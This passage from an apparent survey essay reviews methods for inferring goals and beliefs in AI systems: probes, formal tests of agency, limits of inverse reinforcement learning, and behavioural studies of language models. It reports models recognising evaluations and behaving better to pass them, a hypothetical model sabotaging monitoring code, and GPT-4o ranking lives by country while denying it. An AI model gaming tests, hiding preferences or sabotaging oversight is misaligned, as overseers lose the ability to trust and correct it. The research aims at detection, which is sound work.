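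They tried this on networks similar to the one Mini and colleagues studied. One network went for the cheese, one went to the top right corner and one was untrained. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese more accurately in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two. The researchers then added a red gem to the mazes. The cheese-seeking network's later layers contained plenty of information about the cheese, but roughly as little about the gem as the untrained network's did.

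Evidence that a network tracks cheese suggests that cheese matters to it, but doesn't show whether the network seeks or avoids cheese, because avoiding it also requires tracking it. The method also failed to identify the goal of reaching the corner, because all the networks tracked the corner. Chalmers's distinction between a concept and an attitude therefore matters even for networks that navigate mazes. Deception is a good reason to look inside a system, but these probes could not yet show whether a deceptive system was trying to bring about an outcome or prevent it.

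### Starting from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside a model is the best way to find its beliefs and goals. They criticise the common practice of listing criteria for a belief, looking for an internal state that meets them, and concluding that the state is a belief. The usual criteria are that beliefs are mostly true, fit together, work the same way across topics and guide what the system does.

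Much of this work uses probes for truth. Researchers give a model statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, and later probes did better. But Friedman and Duede argue that even a successful probe could not distinguish belief from acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, and stop assuming it when a friend asks for her honest opinion.

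Belief and acceptance both guide action and have to fit with other things a person takes for granted, so we have to tell them apart by how they change. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on the practical stakes. If a model that handles purchasing treated a supplier's safety certificate as genuine when ordering pencils but not when ordering brakes, despite having the same evidence both times, that would suggest it had only accepted that the certificate was genuine. A probe trained on a single set of true and false sentences would not reveal this, because nothing in the sentences changes the stakes.

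This is a good argument against probing in a narrow range of situations, but researchers could also run a probe while they vary the stakes. Friedman and Duede reply that designing suitable data would itself be a research task. This practical difficulty also applies to behavioural tests, since somebody has to design those situations too. Combining probes with behavioural tests could be worthwhile. If the model answered that it trusted the certificate in both cases, but the probe's reading changed with the stakes, researchers would have found a difference that its answers didn't show.

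Friedman and Duede raise similar doubts about research on models' desires and intentions. Their positive proposal comes from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers were paying too much attention to neural circuits and too little to what animals do. One of their examples is a kind of fish that produces a weak electric field and finds objects in the dark by sensing how they distort it. When two of these fish meet, each changes its signal so that the two signals do not interfere. Scientists had mapped this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the fish's whole body. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that signals covering the whole body mainly come from other fish, while prey affects a small area. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

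The scientists could have kept recording from the same neurons without finding the filter, because they were giving the fish the wrong signals. An interpretability researcher can make the same mistake by tracing a network's computation on inputs that do not engage the behaviour being studied. However, watching the fish taught the scientists how to find a mechanism, so the example supports studying behaviour first but gives no reason to study only behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues wanted researchers to combine the two, and Friedman and Duede agree that mechanistic work is worth pursuing, though they do not expect it to provide most of the answers.

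The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author make a more general case against mechanistic work, based on the study of complex systems. The behaviour of such systems depends on interactions among a great many parts, so examining the parts separately may reveal little about the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a similar claim about groups of AI agents, which they compare to flocks of birds and markets. But whether the claim holds for a single network is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the behaviour. Some computations are simple enough to trace, as the modular arithmetic example shows, but a tendency to favour one supplier across hundreds of negotiations may be too complex.

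Friedman and Duede think that many practical questions about language models can be answered without deciding whether the models have beliefs. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated an issue or read about it, their stated views and their choices shifted. Anyone deploying a model can use this result, whatever they think about machine belief. But it does not establish why the models changed, because a model that had been persuaded might look the same as one that had inferred which answer the conversation called for.

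This approach also has trouble with new situations. Friedman and Duede say that behaviour in one context need not carry over to another, and they see the resulting caution as an advantage. But a company wants to know what its purchasing model will do in untested negotiations. The problem is worse if the model can detect when it is being tested. Friedman and Duede mention this as a possibility that behavioural researchers will have to design around, but models have already detected tests.

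### Judging explanations by their use

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

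*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025, argues for a change of direction. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks more or less completely, but over the previous year it had turned to choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and using whatever method solves them. In support, the paper cites Anthropic's researchers, who were able to repair a test that had stopped working with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Claude.

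The team gave several reasons for the change. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. Many behaviours that now matter involve long chains of thought, tools and repeated interactions, which existing techniques handle badly. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts may also compensate, so the effect of the removal does not show what the part normally does. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth explaining in its own right, such as apparent scheming.

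The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with only a few active units. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more when it tried to use the autoencoders for practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but researchers who already knew what they wanted to study did better by building a dataset for it.

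Google DeepMind now recommends that researchers check their work against a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real aim. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and using complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

This position favours neither kind of explanation in principle, but some of the problems the team considers most useful are about agents. In a companion post, Google DeepMind imagines a model introducing a security flaw into critical monitoring code. Developers would need to know whether the model was scheming or confused. The team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. It therefore aims to gather evidence about why a model did one particular thing, not to prove that the model is safe in general. For the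 purchasing model, this would mean investigating a single suspicious contract without first listing all the model's goals.

One objection is that success on a proxy task is not the same as understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every lie that mattered. In the experiment with Claude, the direction the researchers subtracted might have been involved in misbehaviour as well as in recognising tests, so removing it could have caused some of the misaligned behaviour they then measured. The rise from 0% to 8% cannot rule this out by itself. Google DeepMind does not think it happened, but mentions it as something to check.

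The team replies that researchers can choose tasks that require understanding. A hypothesis about a model should predict what happens when someone changes its activations or slightly changes its prompt. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply, and the team reports that it does. This tests a claim about the mechanism, but it does not show whether the model refuses because it wants to avoid harm. A proxy task for that question would need a model whose goal somebody already knew.

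Researchers can train a goal into a model and ask colleagues who do not know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind cites one such exercise as its example of a proxy task about understanding, but notes that the colleagues had access to documents that included some of the suspicious ones used in training. A good text search could therefore lead them to the goal without any insight into the model.

Another critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objects to planning research around its expected usefulness. The critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and might never have developed them if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks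 and then looking for a prediction to test. Two weeks is very little time to develop a theory of how networks come to have goals, though the team allows researchers to continue if they see signs of progress.

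## Detecting agents and goals from behaviour: the formal definitions

By Dennett's test, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts what it does. This leaves open how good the prediction has to be and what to compare it with. Three groups, each including researchers from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), have proposed precise tests that don't involve looking inside the system. The first compares two explanations of the same behaviour, one with a goal and one without. The second checks how the system would behave if its actions had different effects. The third measures how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts the system's choices.

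### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the idea that we can describe any system in two ways. A device description lists how the system responds to its inputs, while an agent description names something the system is trying to maximise. For a falling stone, the device description is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a policy network that can play well without searching ahead. The agent description of this network is much simpler, because the device description is mostly a huge list of weights.

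To turn this into a measurement, an observer draws up a set of possible devices and a set of possible goals, and works out how probable the observed moves are under each. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = A / (A + B)

where A is the average probability of the moves if the system is an agent with one of the goals, and B is their average probability if it is one of the devices. Agents need not be perfect. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes a best move for its goal most or some of the time, and they average over all possible error rates.

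They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to what was in the square ahead and to its own last move, which makes 24 situations and more than 10<sup>14</sup> fixed rules. The observer does not know the rule in advance, so the first time the triangle is in a given situation, the device explanation gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle is in that situation again, the move it made before gets 2/5, and so on.

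The table shows how badly each explanation predicted various paths. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
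| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow path also counts as an agent's, because that balloon was hard to reach and a fixed rule was unlikely to get there. The path that changes direction favours an agent only if the observer allows for agents that occasionally switch goals. Otherwise the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation is preferred.

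The results depend on which explanations are included in the comparison. Orseau and colleagues argue that the triangle following the walls might seem to want to avoid them, but that this impression fades once we notice the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The experiment did not test this because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither explanation fits it well. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, which is better than both.

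One could instead let the devices be all possible computer programs, with shorter programs more probable. But some of those programs are planners that take a goal and compute how to reach it, so the description of an agent as a device would never be much longer than a planner. Every agent is also a mechanism, so the comparison is informative only if something limits the devices. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, because it depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

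### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with this approach. If a system makes only one left-or-right choice, its behaviour is already so simple that describing it by a goal is no simpler. The approach also considers only what the system actually does, not what it would do if its circumstances changed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does exactly what something that wanted to stop the water would do, but the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider.

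Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

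Three ordinary variables describe a single trial: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it comes about across all trials. These are, in order, the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. The distinction matters because the mouse will choose as before if an experimenter secretly moves the cheese in one trial, but if the experimenter changes where the cheese usually is and runs many trials, the mouse can learn about the change and adapt.

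To discover whether there is an agent, the experimenter changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. Make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. Choosing right now gets the cheese only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left. Because its decision rule responded, the experimenter draws an arrow from the slipping mechanism to the decision rule. Putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time also makes the mouse switch, which adds an arrow from the cheese mechanism.
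2. Find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so there is no such link to cut, and that arrow remains.
3. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should also stop responding to where the cheese usually is.

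The algorithm then labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the utility that the decision serves. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under certain strong assumptions. For instance, agents must choose optimally after every change, and the experimenter must be able to set each mechanism at will. A real mouse that learned slowly or never noticed the change could fail the test despite wanting the cheese.

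The method can reveal influence that is easy to miss. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because their clicks then become easier to predict. One proposed remedy rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past users' clicks. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. By their definition, the system could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

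Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The same usually applies to a network trained by reinforcement learning, where rewards shape the policy. Its weights no longer change after training, so it cannot adapt if "left" starts to mean "right". On this view, the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Language models are less clear-cut, because a user can tell a model that the controls have been swapped, and it may adapt without any change to its weights.

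### How much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction but measures it by degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), requires a candidate utility function, such as one that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

They first ask what behaviour to expect from a system that pursues this utility function with a given level of skill. To avoid assuming anything else about the system, they take the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Doing this for every achievable average produces a range of policies, from one that always does the worst thing, through pure chance, to one that always does the best. They then pick the policy in this range that best predicts the real system, and compare it with guessing at random:

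MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>m</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's real policy and m is one of the policies in the range for the utility function U. The expression m(d | s) is the probability that m assigns to d, the choice the system makes in situation s, and n is the number of available choices. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the situations and choices that arise when the system follows π.

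Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits:

- If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model gives each of its choices a probability of 1, compared with 0.5 for chance. The score is log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.5) = 1 bit.
- If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so does the best model. When the mouse goes to the cheese, the model beats chance by log<sub>2</sub>(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. When it goes the other way, the model does worse than chance by 1.32 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits.
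- If the mouse goes to the cheese 50% of the time, no model in the range beats chance, and the score is 0.

A mouse that always goes right also scores 0. It is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so knowing where the cheese is does not help predict where the mouse will go. MEG therefore measures only the predictability that comes from the supposed goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese 20% of the time scores 0.28 bits, the same as the one that goes there 80% of the time, so MEG does not show whether a system is pursuing the goal or avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative sign to systems that do worse than chance.

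The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so ten two-way choices can provide up to 10 bits. If researchers don't know what the goal might be, they can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score of the best policy for the known goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the real one did.

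MacDermott and colleagues were inspired by Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* but object to several features of it. *Discovering Agents* does not define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the same mouse in the same grid counts as an agent if the model labels some variables as mechanisms, but not if it omits the labels. The algorithm also needs the model to include variables for the agent's utility, whereas MacDermott and colleagues add utility as a hypothesis about the system, which they consider closer to Dennett. They also prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, and to use a method that researchers can run on a computer rather than a largely theoretical one.

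The objection about labels is a fair criticism of the formal definition, but in an experiment the labels reflect a real difference in whether a change lasts long enough for the mouse to learn about it. MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that the older approach has an important advantage over MEG, which depends on the situations the system happens to encounter. If the exit is always in the top right corner, "reach the exit" and "reach the corner" predict the marker's moves equally well and get the same score. The older approach could separate a real goal from one that merely coincided with it by changing how the world works and watching the system respond. They suggest combining the two approaches, but leave this to future work.

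### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The paper also criticises the search for goals inside networks, but most of its examples are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse.

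In one variation, there is no cheese in the grid, and the formula gives the mouse a score of 0. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so every policy earns the same utility. The formula predicts the mouse's behaviour using the most random of these policies, which does no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude instead that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence, since random wandering is as good as any other strategy. This would be a problem for a definition that only tested whether behaviour was optimal.

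Rajcic and Søgaard address this result in a footnote, replying that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so strictly speaking all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they are all no more goal-directed than random choice. The same calculation covers two further examples, a stone that cannot move and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. The mouse can score above 0 only if the utility function assigns more utility to one route than the other, and that would be a different goal.

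The example shows a limit of the measure, because a hungry mouse that frantically searches the empty grid also scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and warn that a lack of evidence does not mean that there is no goal. In this case, an obvious way to test for a goal is to put cheese in the grid and measure MEG again.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece or any piece. It might want to eat the cheese now, secure it for later, or stop being hungry. If the mouse can achieve these goals in the grid only by reaching the one piece of cheese, they all give the same utility function and the same score.

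MEG has particular trouble telling means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through the cheese, it will score at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. MEG therefore cannot show that the cheese is only a means. Kenton and colleagues' test could in principle, because an experimenter could feed the mouse the same amount whatever it did and see whether it still adapted when the cheese moved. Other possible goals need other experiments, such as offering two kinds of cheese, and there will always be some distinction that nobody has tested. The definitions do not solve this problem, which also arises when we try to work out what another person wants. It is a reason to run more tests rather than to think that the tests measure nothing.

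In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice make decisions at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and observe what the other decides. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop that MEG's causal models do not allow. Rajcic and Søgaard add that methods from game theory can handle such cases, but that the amount of computation grows exponentially.

Part of the difficulty comes from how they set up the example, since neither mouse can observe a decision the other has not yet made. If each mouse sees the other's previous move, the loop disappears. A researcher could then measure one mouse by treating the other as part of its environment, as long as the other's policy stays fixed. Kenton and colleagues' models do allow loops between decision rules, and their algorithm can find several agents in one system. But they report that it fails when agents share a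 utility. If a human and a robot both want the same outcome, the algorithm labels all their decisions as belonging to a single agent, and it would presumably make the same mistake with two cooperating mice. The two-mice case exposes gaps in both methods, but a quantity can be objective even if it takes a lot of computation to measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right on one point, that the answer depends on how the researcher describes the situation. Kenton and colleagues accept this. If the researcher's model leaves out the cheese, their algorithm will identify position as what the mouse cares about. MEG has the same problem in a more extreme form. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. Conversely, a company that did not record which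 supplier won each contract would find little evidence that its purchasing model favoured one.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about humans overriding AI systems, treats this dependence as a strength, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Two researchers who agree on the variables and the utility function will calculate the same score, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists know how to convert speeds between frames, while nobody has a general rule for choosing the variables. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents.

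### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's objective from its actions, where the objective is a reward function that scores each step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) starts from the observation that several reward functions usually fit the same policy. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the whole policy, so more data does not resolve it.

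Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose one reward function gives the grid network a reward for reaching the exit, and another also adds a point for every step towards the exit and subtracts one for every step away. The total of the extra points depends only on where the marker starts and finishes, so the best route is the same under both. The ambiguity between reaching the exit and reaching the corner is more serious, because those two reward functions have different best routes once the exit moves.

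An observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's objective leads to its actions. Without one, the observer cannot tell whether the agent has an unwanted objective or mistaken beliefs about its environment. Most methods assume that agents act optimally apart from some random errors, but people do not, and networks may not. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner that infers the behavioural model and the objective together from the same data, guided only by a preference for the simplest combination, will always have unsatisfactory solutions available to it.

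*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that observing an agent in several tasks reduces the ambiguity, because a reward function then has to fit the agent's behaviour in all of them. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result that an observer who can design the agent's environments can identify its goal by experiment. The result also requires the agent to see its whole environment, act optimally and generalise perfectly to new situations. Arghal and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

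Even knowing an agent's goal would not be enough to predict what it will do, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict in a new environment under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent has a model of the world, chooses what is best according to that model, and is right about the effects of its actions in its training environment. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise.

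Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 worked for half. For everyone else, each treatment worked a third of the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them that level of blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world, here called A and B, that fit the training data perfectly but disagree about the new patients:

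| Share of patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A will choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. The two AIs have the same goal and have behaved identically so far. Their models differ in what they imply about the 60% of patients who had a different blood pressure in training. Nobody has seen how those patients would respond to the treatments if their blood pressure were changed.

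The bounds follow from this gap. Among the 40% whose blood pressure was already at that level, treatment 1 helped everyone and treatment 0 helped half, so treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2 across all patients. For the remaining 60%, the AI might believe anything from "treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 never does" to the reverse, which could raise or lower that advantage by up to 0.6. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. Since this range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

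Predictions improve when the new environment resembles the old one. If 90% of the training patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the known advantage would be 0.45 and the unknown part at most 0.1 either way, so the AI would certainly choose treatment 1. Observing the agent in several environments can also narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and the observer does not know what the AI will assume about the change, the observer cannot use past behaviour to rule out any choice.

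An observer cannot infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the original environment. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group. The AI's beliefs about how much harm it causes are easier to infer, because its behaviour sets both a lower and an upper limit on them.

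All these results assume that the observer knows the goal. An AI trained to improve a measurable sign of health may have learned to pursue its own notion of health, which usually agrees with that sign. Suppose when the sign is good, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The AI might then consider treatment 1 worse by as much as 0.64, rather than 0.4. If the observer can assume nothing about how the sign and the AI's notion are related, the observer can infer nothing from the AI's past choices about which treatment it will prefer for the new patients.

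## Behavioural experiments on what language models pursue

A researcher can give a language model a goal and see how hard the model works towards it, whereas an observer has to guess what a mouse in a grid might want. However, as Arghal and colleagues warn, a model that keeps failing may be pursuing the goal but unable to reach it.

### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this problem by comparing each model with itself. They measure how well it does each step of a task on its own, then calculate how well it would do the whole task if it did every step to that standard. If its actual performance is worse, they treat the difference as a lack of goal-directedness.

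In their simplest task, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues record its errors there, add errors drawn from that record to the true heights in the tower task, and see which two blocks would then look tallest. After 10,000 repetitions, they know how tall a tower the model should manage on average. The score is

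goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8, 9 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 16.5 cm on average. If the model measures well enough to average 18.8 cm but actually averages 18 cm, its score is (18 − 16.5) / (18.8 − 16.5), or about 0.65. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by building the best tower its measurements allow.

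In the second task, the model gets the heights and has to plan two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes interrupts with an excerpt from Wikipedia. In the fourth, it has to do all of this and measure the heights itself.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. They also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies. Most of the eight scored below 1, the full mark, on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that involve measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that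 it should probably take more readings, and started building without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something more stable than a reaction to one prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

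One function-level explanation is that models become less accurate as a conversation gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they received the whole task at once, so length cannot be the full explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, did sometimes get worse in long conversations.

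An effect of training for short answers is harder to rule out. Everitt and colleagues accept that developers may have trained models to be brief and finish promptly, and compare this to an animal that saves energy while pursuing food. On this view, brevity is a second goal that competes with building the tower. But training could simply have made "move on to the next step" a more probable continuation than "measure again". When measuring is the whole task, there is no next step, so the model would take more readings without pursuing accuracy any more than before.

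A system that weighs accuracy against effort should take extra measurements where they could change its decision, while one following a simple habit should measure every block equally often. In another published run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. This looks more like weighing than habit, but one run is weak evidence of how often models do this.

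### Fitting a utility function to choices

Everitt and colleagues measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ask what models prefer when nobody has given them a goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and put the options in both orders.

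From the answers, they estimated a mean utility μ and a spread σ for each outcome. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has a mean utility of 1, y has 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

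Researchers can calculate utilities for any set of answers, so they test whether those utilities also predict choices left out of the calculation. The predictions would fail if the model's preferences formed loops, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce loops in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Across 23 models, the utility function predicted choices better as the models got larger.

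Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that some of them are alarming. They fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives in different countries, and found that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

These preferences might depend on how the question is asked. Goldstein and Levinstein would not see much of a pattern in a goal that disappears when someone rephrases the question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The utilities stayed much the same when they asked in seven languages, added typing errors, changed the wording, used labels such as "Red" and "Blue", or placed the questions in the middle of long software logs.

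The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference when they have to choose, so they average over both orders and count such cases as 50–50, which makes the utility function fit better. However, averaging would also improve the fit if the models were just biased towards one letter, so the better fit does not show that they were indifferent. The rewordings also kept the forced choice between two options, so they cannot show whether GPT-4o would still rank lives by country if it could answer that all lives count equally.

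Even a perfectly stable ranking might not be the model's own. A network that has learnt from text how good or bad people consider various outcomes could answer consistently without using that ranking for anything else. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play American politicians and fitted a utility function to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. These preferences are sensible, but they belong to the characters. The default assistant's preferences may belong to a character too, and a larger model might play it more consistently just because it predicts text better. This would also explain why the utilities of large models resemble one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

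The case for real preferences is stronger if the utilities predict what a model does outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the "A" and "B" answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its answers to open questions matched its utilities 30% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. This suggests that the "A" and "B" answers and the open answers have a common source, although many of the model's preferences may not have needed to change. Both experiments tested only what models say they would choose, so it would be stronger evidence if a model that ranked its own survival highly also resisted being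 shut down during a task.

### Pleasing the grader or the user

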